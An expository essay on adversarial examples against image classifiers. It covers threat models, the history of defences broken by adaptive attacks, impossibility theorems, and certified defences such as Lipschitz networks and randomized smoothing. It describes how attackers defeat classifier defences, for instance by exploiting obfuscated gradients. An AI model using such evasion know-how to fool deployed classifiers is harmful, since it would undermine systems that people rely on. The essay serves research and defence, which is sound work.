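# Is a guarantee against every attacker impossible? What has been proved about adversarial robustness

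## Adversarial perturbations and the claim that no guarantee is possible

Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a machine-learning system keeps giving correct outputs when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Most of the theory concerns classifiers, functions that give each input one label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email. In 2013 Christian Szegedy, Battista Biggio and their respective co-authors showed that a small change to an image, often too small to notice, can change the label a classifier gives it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, by Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, includes a photograph of a peacock that a neural network labels correctly, beside a copy that looks the same but that the network labels a scorpion. The survey adds that experiments suggest almost any image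 can be altered to cause such an error.

Many people have since proposed defences, and others have broken most of them, usually soon after publication. This history has led to the claim that no classifier can be guaranteed to withstand every attacker. Some versions of the claim are theorems, some are false, and some are hunches that experience supports. We can tell them apart with a few definitions and an image small enough to do the calculations by hand.

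### A four-pixel image

Suppose a grey image has two rows of two pixels, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The left column holds 0.6 and 0.7, and the right column holds 0.5 and 0.4. The label should name the brighter side. The classifier computes a score by subtracting the sum of the right column from the sum of the left, and returns "left" if the score is above zero and "right" otherwise. The score here is 1.3 − 0.9 = 0.4, so the label is "left".

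An attacker can change the input in many ways to get the label "right". Here are two, with the size of each change under the three usual measures of distance.

| Change | Number of changed entries (ℓ0) | Euclidean distance (ℓ2) | Largest change to any entry (ℓ∞) | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both left pixels down by 0.15, both right pixels up by 0.15 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.15 | −0.2 |
| One left pixel from 0.7 down to 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.1 |

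The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The one-pixel change is the smaller of the two by the number of entries changed, but the larger by both other measures. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, find that the choice of distance can also dramatically affect how strong an impossibility result one can prove.

The perturbation set is the collection of changed versions that the attacker may submit, for instance every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.05. It is one part of the threat model, the full statement of what the attacker may change, know and compute. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. It follows an old principle of cryptography in assuming that the attacker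 knows exactly how the defence works. The attacker's capabilities must be limited, because an attacker who can flip bits in the stored network or replace the image altogether trivially defeats any defence of this kind. The limit also determines what counts as breaking a defence. If a defence is claimed to withstand Euclidean changes up to 1.5, an adversarial example at distance 3 may be interesting but does not disprove the claim.

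It remains to say when the attacker has won, and here the literature is less tidy than one would like. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three definitions in common use:

- prediction change: the new label differs from the old label;
- corrupted instance: the new label differs from the true label of the original image;
- error region: the new label is wrong for the new image.

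The definitions disagree about the first row of the table. The classifier's label has changed, and the new label differs from the original image's true label, so the attack succeeded by two of the definitions. But the altered image is brighter on the right, so "right" is the correct answer for it, and by the error-region definition the classifier made no error. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) points out that the error-region and prediction-change definitions agree if the classifier labeled the original correctly and the change is too small to alter the true label, but that neither condition holds in general. The error-region definition is arguably what people mean by a mistake, but it is also the hardest to measure, because nobody has true labels for all the altered images.

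Adversarial risk is the probability that a random input has some member of its perturbation set on which the classifier errs. Carlini and colleagues write the general quantity as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')<\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

The inner part of the formula is the largest loss $L$ of the classifier $f$ over all changed versions $x'$ of an input $x$ whose distance $D$ from $x$ is below the limit $\epsilon$. The outer part averages this largest loss over inputs. If the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the average is the adversarial risk, where the true label $y$ of $x$ is also used as the true label of $x'$.

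### Why the guarantee does not mention the attacker

The guarantee depends on the maximum in that formula. Suppose the attacker may change each of the four pixels by at most 0.05. Each change can lower the score by at most 0.05, so every image in the perturbation set scores at least 0.4 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.2 and gets the label "left".

That calculation does not depend on who is attacking. An attacker who knows the rule can choose the worst image in the set, which scores 0.2, while one who guesses at random may never find it. Even an attacker using a method not yet invented can only submit an image from the set, and the calculation covers every image in it. This makes the guarantee attacker-independent. A proof of such a guarantee for one model and one input is called a certificate, and researchers can produce certificates for real networks as well as toy ones.

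The guarantee depends on the set of perturbations allowed. The robust radius, the distance from an input to the nearest input with a different label, is 0.1 here if distance means the largest change to any pixel, and 0.2 if it means Euclidean distance. If the attacker may instead change one pixel by any amount, there is no guarantee, because turning the 0.7 pixel black brings the score to −0.3. The same classifier therefore has a guarantee on this image for some perturbation sets but not for others. Much confusion about impossibility comes from leaving out which perturbation set is meant.

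For four pixels, the worst case is simple arithmetic. For a large network, as Carlini and colleagues note, the exact maximum is usually intractable, so researchers estimate it by attacking the model. An attack may find only some members of the set, and the worst one it finds may be much milder than the worst one that exists. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, treat the result of an attack as a stand-in for the true adversarial risk, and warn that a model can do well on it simply because the attack searches badly. When they tried a different kind of search on several recent defences, accuracy fell to near zero. Random testing is even worse at finding failures. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

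Dimension makes the search more rewarding for the attacker. In the four-pixel rule the small changes add up to four times the limit. Bastounis and colleagues give the general form for a classifier that, like this one, takes a weighted sum: the score can move by the number of pixels, times the limit per pixel, times the average size of the weights. With a hundred thousand pixels, changes that no eye could detect can shift the score a long way. (Whether they shift it far enough depends on how far the typical score lies from zero, which may also grow with the number of pixels.)

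### Two kinds of folklore

Specialists often call the impossibility of guarantees "folklore", meaning that people repeat it without citing a source. They use the word for two different situations.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tell people who test defences that any classifier should have 0% robustness once the attacker may change the image without limit. They give no proof or reference, and none seems necessary, because the attacker can swap in an image that gets another label. But this argument assumes that the classifier uses at least two labels. A classifier that returns "left" for every image is useless, but no attacker can change its answer, so it is perfectly robust on images that really are brighter on the left.

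In other cases there is no proof. People expect defences to fail because they have watched them fail for years. That expectation may be well founded, but it is not a theorem, and someone who says "no classifier is robust against every attacker" could be stating a proved result or only this expectation.

### The record of broken defences

Many failed defenses support this expectation. The early defense was adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data until the model labels them correctly. It worked against the simple attack that supplied the examples but failed against stronger ones. Shafahi and colleagues list the defenses that followed: distillation (training one network on the outputs of another), special activation functions, and programs that clean the image before the classifier receives it. Attacks defeated all of these too. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner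 tested ten methods for detecting adversarial examples and evaded them all.

Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defences accepted for the 2018 meeting of ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full knowledge of the model, but none came with a proof. Seven worked by making the gradient, which attack programs follow to increase the model's error, useless or misleading, without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly, under the threat model set out in each defence's paper. The nine also included a later, stronger version of adversarial training, which did not rely on this effect. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, it still labelled 47% of images correctly under attack when each pixel value could change by up to 0.031, and the attacks did not invalidate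 the claims made for it.

Two years later Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, did the same to thirteen more defences from leading conferences. This study is more telling because the researchers who proposed those defences knew that earlier ones had been broken, and had tried to attack their own work with methods tailored to it. In slides for a talk, Carlini (2022) compared the field with symmetric-key cryptography. He described the AES cipher as "basically perfect" and wrote that researchers on adversarial examples "can't stop publishing defenses that are broken by undergrads".

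This record turned people towards theory. Shafahi and colleagues write that the lack of success at building robust defences led them to ask whether adversarial attacks are inevitable. They then proved that such attacks are inevitable for certain classes of problems. Bastounis and colleagues describe the same sequence in the field as a whole, where experimenters saw that attackers had the advantage and researchers later proved theorems to explain it.

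Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective, and note that the academic community typically no longer regards breaking a single defence as a research contribution. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, call robustness to small bounded changes a "toy" problem and say that it remains largely unsolved after a decade. In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still described a persistent cycle in which defences are proposed and then broken, with two exceptions. The first, adversarial training, holds up in tests, but it scales poorly with model size, lowers accuracy on ordinary images and does not carry over to other threat models. The second, certified defences, comes with proofs, but these typically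 cover only the smallest of the changes that a person would fail to notice.

### What the failures are evidence for

The failure of thirty-odd defences justifies expecting a new defence without a proof to fail too. It does not show that every possible defence must fail, and the problem with that inference is not only that induction is fallible.

The failures are not independent. Seven of the ICLR defences shared a single flaw, so counting them as seven separate defeats overstates the evidence. Carlini found the same flaw in later defences whose papers had argued at length that they did not have it. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (2025) suggests that this cycle occurs because researchers built the defences in response to specific attacks, and such defences do not typically resist different ones. If that is right, the record would look much the same even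 if robust classifiers existed and nobody had searched for them properly. However, Tramèr and colleagues chose their thirteen defences to illustrate a diverse set of strategies, and no single line of attack would have defeated them all. This makes a shared mistake a less complete explanation, and it is the best evidence in the record for a more fundamental obstacle.

The sample also leaves out the cases that matter most for the claim. Athalye and colleagues reasonably omitted two ICLR papers with provable security claims because they were studying defences without proofs, so their survey cannot show that proofs are impossible.

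Athalye and colleagues observe that an attacker needs only one way past a defence, while a defender must show that no attack can succeed. This burden of proof is reversed for the claim that no guarantee is possible. Anyone who makes that claim must rule out every classifier, including those nobody has built, and a single classifier with a valid guarantee would refute it. The four-pixel rule already refutes the crudest version of the claim. Carlini, who has probably broken more defences than anyone, nonetheless writes that he believes in the research and that the field should aim for robust classifiers.

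A claim of impossibility needs a proof, but several checks should come before reading it. The first is to establish which classifiers, inputs and perturbations the claim covers. The second is to look for an existing guarantee that the claim would rule out. If there is one, the argument contains a mistake, and all that remains is to find it. If there is none, the next check is whether the claim says only that some input near a boundary between labels can have its label changed by a perturbation, which is easy to show, or that most inputs can, which is hard. Theorems about most inputs rely on assumptions about the data, the type of classifier, the measure of distance and sometimes what the attacker knows, and they do not apply to systems that do not meet those assumptions. The last step is to check the proof line by line, with the most care if it is recent and few people have looked for errors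 in it.

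## Stating the claim: what the guarantee has to hold for

To find out which classifiers, inputs and perturbations a claim covers, it helps to write the claim in terms of the robust radius. For a classifier $f$ and a distance $d$, the robust radius of an input $x$ is

$$\rho_f(x)=\inf\{\,d(x,x') : f(x')\neq f(x)\,\}.$$

Here inf means the smallest distance in the set, or the value the distances approach if there is no smallest one. A certificate for changes up to $\epsilon$ is a proof that $\rho_f(x)>\epsilon$. If $f$ gives every input the same label, the set is empty, and by convention the radius is infinite.

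A constant classifier therefore passes every test of that kind, so "no classifier is robust" is false unless the claim is limited to classifiers that meet a further condition, usually being accurate or at least using two labels. Below, "useful" means meeting that condition.

### Six readings of one sentence

The claim that no guarantee can hold against every attacker can mean any of the following, where $\delta$ is the share of inputs on which the guarantee may fail.

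| Reading | What the guarantee must hold for | In symbols | What its impossibility would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Every attacker within a fixed perturbation set, at one given input | $\rho_f(x)>\epsilon$ | No useful classifier has a certificate there |
| Global | The same, at every input | $\rho_f(x)>\epsilon$ for all $x$ | Every useful classifier has a weak spot somewhere |
| Distributional | The same, at most inputs drawn from a distribution $D$ | $\Pr_{x\sim D}[\rho_f(x)>\epsilon]\ge 1-\delta$ | Every useful classifier is weak on more than a share $\delta$ of inputs |
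| Distribution-free | The same, whatever $D$ is, for a classifier trained on examples from $D$ | The line above, for every $D$ | Every learning procedure fails on some distribution |
| Every perturbation set | Every rule $U$ for what the attacker may submit | $f(x')=f(x)$ for all $x'$ in $U(x)$, for every $U$ | Every useful classifier fails for some $U$ |
| Efficient | A classifier that an efficient procedure can find | An efficient procedure outputs an $f$ that meets one of the conditions above | Robust classifiers may exist, but nobody can find them in reasonable time |

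A more demanding guarantee is easier to rule out, so ruling it out tells us less. A proof that no useful classifier is globally robust shows only that each one is vulnerable at some input, which may look like television static. A proof that the distributional guarantee is impossible is much more serious, because it concerns inputs that the classifier will receive in use.

The distribution-free reading differs from the global requirement only if the classifier may depend on the distribution, as it does when a learning procedure trains it on examples. If one fixed classifier had to pass for every distribution, we could pick a distribution that always produces the classifier's worst input, and the requirement would become the global one.

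The efficient reading is different because it concerns whether we can find a good classifier, and one may exist even if we can't find it. The University of Cambridge's *Mathematical paradox demonstrates the limits of AI* describes a more extreme result of this type, in which stable and accurate neural networks exist for some problems but no algorithm, fast or slow, can produce one. The result applies only to those problems.

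### An attacker with no limit

The claim is trivially true if the attacker may replace the input with any other, because the guarantee then fails at every input unless the classifier is constant. This does not depend on distance, dimension or how the classifier was trained. A large enough limit on how far the attacker can move the input has the same effect as no limit. For example, two four-pixel images with brightness between 0 and 1 are at most 2 apart in Euclidean distance, so a limit of 2 lets the attacker submit any image.

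This also rules out a guarantee for literally every perturbation set, since the set of all inputs is one of them. A more interesting claim has to restrict the choice, for instance by assuming that the attacker's set comes from a known family but the designer doesn't know which member it is.

### Local and global robustness

Izza and Marques-Silva, in *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), show that no classifier with at least two labels is globally robust if its inputs are real numbers, however small the limit. As an example, they trained a classifier that takes a single number as input, using five points: 0, 0.3 and 0.4 with label 0, and 0.7 and 1 with label 1. Training set the threshold at about 0.6946, which classifies all five correctly.

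The training point nearest the threshold is 0.7, with a robust radius of about 0.0054. If the attacker may change the number by at most 0.005, all five points have certificates. But an input at the threshold gets the label 1, and the slightest decrease changes it to 0, so its radius is zero. The classifier is therefore locally robust at every training point but not globally robust.

Izza and Marques-Silva then looked for such weak spots in five neural networks that classify images. They gave a verification program two copies of each network and used it to search for two inputs, at most $\epsilon$ apart in every pixel, that the copies label differently. For three networks, the program found a pair in under a minute each, even at $\epsilon=0.001$. For the other two, it reached its one-hour limit without an answer. The search allowed any combination of pixel values, so the pairs need not resemble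 a photograph of anything.

From this they conclude that contests which verify networks at sampled inputs are wrong whenever they report robustness. That seems to me too strong to follow from the proof, because the contests are wrong only if "robust" means globally robust. A certificate for one photograph doesn't apply to other photographs, but it is still true of that one, just as the certificates for the five training points are all true.

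Izza and Marques-Silva also claim that nobody can certify the robustness of a useful classifier. They rely on a definition from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), which requires that for any input one can easily obtain a guarantee that the prediction is constant within "some set" around it. Izza and Marques-Silva formalize this with a single $\epsilon$ for all inputs, but the original wording allows a different radius for each input. With different radii, the threshold would be the only input that fails in the one-number example.

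The distributional reading lies between local and global, and Izza and Marques-Silva have better objections to it. We usually have to infer the distribution from a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, and may infer it wrongly. The inputs may change after the system goes into use. And a distribution makes some inputs unlikely without making them impossible. This last point matters most if the attacker can choose the original input as well as the change to it. Such an attacker can look for an input near a boundary, so a guarantee that covers 99% of random inputs gives little protection.

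### When the true label changes too

The robust radius counts any change of label as a success for the attacker. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, by Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, compares this with the two other definitions, which need the true labelling $c$ as well as the classifier $f$. The paper's inputs are lists of yes-or-no entries, like forms with boxes to tick, and every combination is equally likely. The rules it studies require certain entries to be "yes".

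Suppose a form has two boxes. The correct decision is to accept the form if both boxes are ticked and reject it otherwise, and the classifier applies exactly that rule. The attacker may tick or clear one box. Ticking the empty box on a form with one tick changes the decision from "reject" to "accept", and clearing either box on a form with two ticks changes it from "accept" to "reject". No single change alters the decision on an empty form. The attacker can therefore change the decision on three of the four possible forms, even though the classifier decides every form correctly.

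In a larger example, the disagreement is reversed. Suppose the correct rule requires five particular boxes to be ticked, but the classifier has learned to require those five and ten irrelevant ones. It errs on about 3% of random forms. To change its decision, the attacker must usually tick all the missing boxes among the fifteen, which takes 7.5 changes on average. To make it wrong, the attacker only has to tick the missing boxes among the five that matter, which takes about 2.5, because the form then deserves acceptance but the classifier still rejects it.

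| Definition | The attacker succeeds if | Two boxes: share of forms at risk from one change | Fifteen boxes: average number of changes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | $f(x')\neq f(x)$ | 3/4 | 7.5 |
| Corrupted instance | $f(x')\neq c(x)$ | 3/4 | 7.3 |
| Error region | $f(x')\neq c(x')$ | 0 | 2.5 |

The fifteen-box classifier looks three times as robust when measured by prediction change as when measured by error region. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* reports that this is common with FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm that starts with every possible condition and drops the ones the examples contradict. FIND-S can easily keep conditions that do not matter.

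The appropriate definition depends on what the change to the input means. If an applicant ticks a box falsely, the right decision is still the one for the original form, so the corrupted-instance definition fits. If the applicant has since done what the box refers to, the right decision is the one for the new form, so the error-region definition fits.

The choice of definition affects even the trivial argument about an attacker with no limit, which shows that the attacker can change the prediction but not that the new prediction is wrong. Under the error-region definition, a classifier that is right about every input has zero adversarial risk against any attacker, because there is no input it gets wrong. An impossibility theorem that uses this definition therefore has to assume that the classifier already makes some errors, as the theorem about strings of bits in the same paper does.

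All three definitions depend only on whether a suitable $x'$ exists. They allow the attacker full knowledge of the classifier, the true labels and the distribution, and unlimited time to search. This makes an impossibility theorem less alarming, because it may prove the existence of an attack that nobody can find.

### Twelve theorems in one survey

Bastounis and colleagues sort twelve rigorous results by their assumptions. Their survey is due to appear in 2026 in the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions A*, according to the University of Edinburgh's *List of Publications for D. J. Higham*. For each result they record the kind of classifier, the training data, the data under attack, the measure of distance, whether an algorithm for the attack is available, and whether the result is asymptotic. A result is asymptotic if the attack becomes certain to exist, or the change it needs becomes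 vanishingly small, only as the number of dimensions grows without limit.

Counting the twelve by classifier and by attacked data gives this:

| | Any input | Random inputs | Specially constructed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any classifier | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Restricted kind of classifier | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The version of the claim that people tend to repeat belongs in the top-left cell, which is empty. All six results that cover any classifier assume that the attacked inputs are drawn at random from some distribution, so they belong to the distributional reading. The three results that cover any input restrict the classifier: one is about linear classifiers, one about linear approximations to neural networks, and one about networks with random weights, a case that Bastounis and colleagues themselves call somewhat artificial.

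Nine of the twelve results in the table are asymptotic, so one still has to work out what each implies for an image of a given size, which may be very little. Seven of the twelve come with an algorithm for the attack. Six use only Euclidean distance and two use only the largest change to any entry, so those eight are of little use to someone worried about an attacker who repaints a few pixels.

Two of the results are about networks of a fixed design, and neither shows that robust classification is impossible. The first shows that, for any given depth and layer sizes, there are data on which every accurate network of that size is vulnerable to attack, while some larger network is both accurate and stable. The second shows that there are data for which some perfectly accurate networks of a single design are robust and others are vulnerable. The difficulty in that case is ending up with a robust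 network, whose weights can be arbitrarily close to those of a vulnerable one.

I think the survey's table needs a column for the definition of success. Its rows for a theorem by Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi and one by Gilmer and colleagues differ only in the asymptotic column. Yet *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* notes that Fawzi and colleagues prove only that the prediction changes, whereas Gilmer and colleagues use the error-region definition.

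The survey's introductory example has the same ambiguity. It labels random points on a high-dimensional sphere by hemisphere. Most points lie very near the equator. On a sphere of radius 1 in 10,000 dimensions, at least 99% are within 0.1 of the plane that separates the hemispheres. Bastounis and colleagues conclude that even the true classifier is vulnerable to small changes. But its label changes only when the point crosses into the other hemisphere, where the new label is correct.

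### What the theorems imply for regulation

Bastounis and colleagues also apply these results to the law. They quote a requirement in the European Union's AI Act that high-risk systems be resilient to unauthorised third parties who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Rules on reliability that are worded generically and contain no numbers, they argue, "must acknowledge the existence of inevitability results". (They describe the act as in force, but their reference for the wording is to amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, before the final law.)

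They are right if such a rule means that no attacker may ever change an output, because only a constant classifier would comply. The case of the unlimited attacker already shows this, without the twelve theorems. But the quoted sentence does not specify a perturbation set, a limit or a share of inputs. If "resilient" means that a system should withstand attack to a degree that suits its use, none of the twelve theorems shows that the duty is impossible to meet.

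The theorems would matter more to a rule with numerical requirements. Suppose a regulator required a classifier to label 95% of images correctly under any change of Euclidean size up to 1.5. A theorem could show that no classifier can comply, provided the images met its assumptions about the data. Bastounis and colleagues acknowledge a gap between the rigorous results and practical computation, and claim only that the theory offers a plausible high-level explanation for the failures people observe.

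Their advice on testing depends less on theory. Several of the papers they review note that random changes do far less harm than deliberately chosen ones. For linear and quadratic classifiers, the ratio of robustness against random changes to robustness against the worst change grows with the square root of the number of dimensions, so it doubles for an image with four times as many pixels. A regulator who tests with random noise could therefore approve a system that any competent attacker would break.

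## Guarantees that hold against every attacker within a stated limit

The guarantee for the four-pixel rule extends to every linear classifier, and the radius has an exact formula. Certificates for networks with billions of parameters work in much the same way, by dividing the gap between the score and the threshold by the fastest rate at which changing the input can close that gap.

### The certificate of a linear classifier

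Suppose a classifier takes two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, computes the score $3x_1+4x_2-5$, and returns "positive" if the score is above zero and "negative" otherwise. The weights are (3, 4) and the offset is −5. The input (3, 4) scores 9 + 16 − 5 = 20, so an attacker who wants the other label has to lower the score by at least 20.

A change $\delta=(\delta_1,\delta_2)$ moves the score by $3\delta_1+4\delta_2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of this shift is at most 5 times the Euclidean length of the change, because the weights have length $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$. Any change shorter than 20/5 = 4 therefore leaves the score above zero. A larger radius would be wrong, because the point (0.6, 0.8) is exactly 4 away and scores zero.

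If the attacker may instead change each entry by up to $r$, the most damaging choice lowers both entries by $r$ and the score by $3r+4r=7r$. The radius is then 20/7, or about 2.86, and the nearest input with the other label is (1/7, 8/7). For any weights $w$ and offset $b$, the two radii are

$$\rho_2(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_2},\qquad \rho_\infty(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\|w\|_1},$$

where $\|w\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of their absolute values. If all $d$ weights have the same size, the Euclidean radius is $\sqrt d$ times the largest-entry radius. That factor causes most of the trouble in high dimensions.

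### From linear classifiers to networks

The same argument works for a network's nonlinear score because it only needs a limit on how fast the score can change. A function has Lipschitz constant $L$ if moving its input by a distance $r$ never changes its output by more than $Lr$. If a score $g$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, changing $x$ by less than $|g(x)|/L$ cannot bring the score to zero. For the linear classifier, $L$ is 5 under the Euclidean distance and 7 under the largest-entry distance, which gives the radii 4 and 20/7 again.

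*Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves the version for several labels. Each rival label has a radius, which is its shortfall in score divided by the Lipschitz constant of the difference between the top score and its own. The certificate is the smallest of these radii. Suppose a network gives "cat" 5 points, "dog" 3 and "fox" 1, and the constants are 4 for cat minus dog and 10 for cat minus fox. The radii are 2/4 = 0.5 for dog and 4/10 = 0.4 for fox, so fox determines the certificate, 0.4, even though it has the lowest score.

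Computing $L$ exactly for a network is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so researchers usually multiply the constants of the layers. The product is always a valid upper limit on $L$, but it can be much too large. Suppose one layer triples the first entry of its input and divides the second by three, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they change nothing, so their true constant is 1, but the product is 3 × 3 = 9, which makes the certified radius a ninth of what the true constant would give.

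One solution is to build the network from parts that each have a Lipschitz constant of 1, so that the product of the constants is also 1. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use rotations and reflections, which preserve Euclidean distances, together with image shifts and absolute values, which never increase them. Small numerical errors build up in the rotations and reflections during training, so the training program replaces each one with the nearest exact rotation or reflection after every pass through the data. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, point out that such networks yield a certificate from a single run.

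### Randomized smoothing

The other main method works for any classifier, including one whose Lipschitz constant is unknown or very large. It classifies many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best possible guarantee for Gaussian noise, which was tighter than two earlier ones.

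Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each entry. Let $p_A$ be the probability that the original classifier gives a noisy copy the most common label, and $p_B$ the probability of the runner-up. The smoothed classifier then keeps its label under every change of Euclidean length less than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right).$$

Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. If the noise is 0.5, the top label has probability 0.99 and the runner-up has probability 0.01, then the radius is 0.25 × (2.326 + 2.326) ≈ 1.163.

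The proof considers the worst classifier that fits these probabilities. An attacker's change shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. Among all classifiers that give 99% of the original cloud the top label, the one whose top-label probability falls most has a straight boundary at right angles to the shift. A shift of length $r$ lowers that probability to $\Phi(2.326-r/0.5)$. The top label still wins at a shift of 1, where its probability is 0.63, ties at 1.163, where it is one half, and loses at 1.2, where it is 0.47. Under the same shift, any other classifier that fits these probabilities gives the top label at least as high a probability.

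For the linear classifier, noise $\sigma$ in each entry gives the score a standard deviation of $5\sigma$, so the input (3, 4) keeps its label with probability $\Phi(20/(5\sigma))=\Phi(4/\sigma)$. The formula turns this into a radius of 4 at every noise level. This equals the input's distance from the decision boundary, so smoothing loses nothing here. Cohen and colleagues also show that nobody can prove a larger radius in general from the two probabilities alone.

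For a network, nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly, so the certification program estimates it:

1. It classifies 100 noisy copies of the image and takes the most frequent label as its candidate.
2. It classifies 100,000 fresh noisy copies and counts how many receive that label.
3. From the count it computes a cautious lower limit for $p_A$, which exceeds the true value with a probability of at most 0.1%.
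4. If the limit is above one half, it returns the label with the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, using the limit in place of $p_A$. Otherwise it abstains.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the limit is about 0.989, and the radius at noise 0.5 falls from 1.163 to about 1.145. Even if all the copies agree, 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius larger than about 3.8 times the noise level, or 1.9 in the example.

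The remaining 0.1% is the chance that, by bad luck, the program's random sampling gives a wrong limit on $p_A$. If the limit is correct, no attack within the radius changes the smoothed classifier's label. Hu and colleagues nonetheless consider smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses because some certificates may be false. This concern is valid if an attacker can submit many inputs and keep any that receive a false certificate. But reducing the risk from one in a thousand to one in a million takes only twice as many samples for the same maximum radius. Time is the larger practical problem. In 2019, certifying one photograph from ImageNet, a large collection in a thousand categories, took 110 seconds.

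The program that people run also differs from the smoothed classifier in the theorem, because it has to estimate the most common label from samples and abstains when the vote is close. The guarantee protects against a wrong label but doesn't prevent an attacker from making the program abstain. Cohen and colleagues warn that a change just inside the radius can make the vote nearly even, so that the program often gives no answer.

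### A score that is attack-independent but guarantees nothing

Weng and colleagues used their theorem to define CLEVER, a robustness score they describe as attack-independent. The theorem gives a guarantee if the Lipschitz constant, or an upper limit on it, is known, but CLEVER only estimates the constant. It computes the gradient of the score difference at 512,000 random points near the input, split into 500 batches, and keeps the largest gradient from each batch. It then fits a statistical distribution to these maxima to estimate the largest gradient anywhere nearby, and divides the score gap by that estimate.

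The calculation is independent of attacks in the sense that it runs none. But a guarantee has to hold against every attack, and the paper's own experiments show that the score does not. Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with the adversarial examples that a strong attack found on Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network. In the worst of their tests, the score was larger than the distance to an actual adversarial example for 25% of images. They reply that the excess was fairly small, which is a fair defence of the score as an estimate, but any excess would make a certificate false.

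Goodfellow (2018) objects in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". He also shows how far off the CLEVER score can be, using an example in which each pixel is rounded to one of 255 levels before a vulnerable network receives it. The images look the same and the network is about as easy to fool as before, but its output is now constant except for jumps where a rounded value changes. Random points almost never land on a jump, so every measured gradient is zero, and CLEVER gives the highest score it allows. CLEVER is meant only for functions with a Lipschitz constant, which a function with jumps lacks. Replacing the jumps with very short, steep ramps gives the function a Lipschitz constant, but the problem remains.

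A follow-up paper, *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), handles such cases by replacing the rounding step with a smooth function when computing gradients. This helps an evaluator who knows that the step is there, but the result is still an estimate.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a stated radius. Accuracy under any attack within that radius can't be lower, as *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) points out.

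Pixel values in the table run from 0 to 1, so 1/255 is one step of brightness. The LipNeXt results come from Hu and colleagues and the smoothing results from Cohen and colleagues. The figures for the largest change to any entry come from a comparison in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025).

| Images | Limit on the change | Method | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
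|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 36/255 (0.141) | LipNeXt | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean, 108/255 (0.424) | LipNeXt | 55.8% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest entry, 2/255 | Training with intervals | 62.7% | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Largest entry, 8/255 | Training with intervals | 35.3% | 52.0% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 36/255 (0.141) | LipNeXt | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean, 1.0 | LipNeXt | 22.4% | 41.0% |
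| ImageNet | Euclidean, 1.0 | Smoothing (2019) | 37% | 57% |

The first row shows that a useful classifier can have a guarantee. The network labels more than four-fifths of these test photographs correctly, and no attacker who stays within 0.141 can change those labels.

LipNeXt holds the record only among methods whose certificates involve no chance. Seven years earlier, smoothing had reached 37% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 on ImageNet, compared with 22.4% for LipNeXt, although the smoothing figure comes from a sample of 500 images and carries the 0.1% risk. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) describes a later setup in which an image-generating model removes the noise before the picture goes to an ordinary pre-trained classifier that is 88.6% accurate on clean images. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (October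 2026) still names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the two leading approaches for Euclidean changes.

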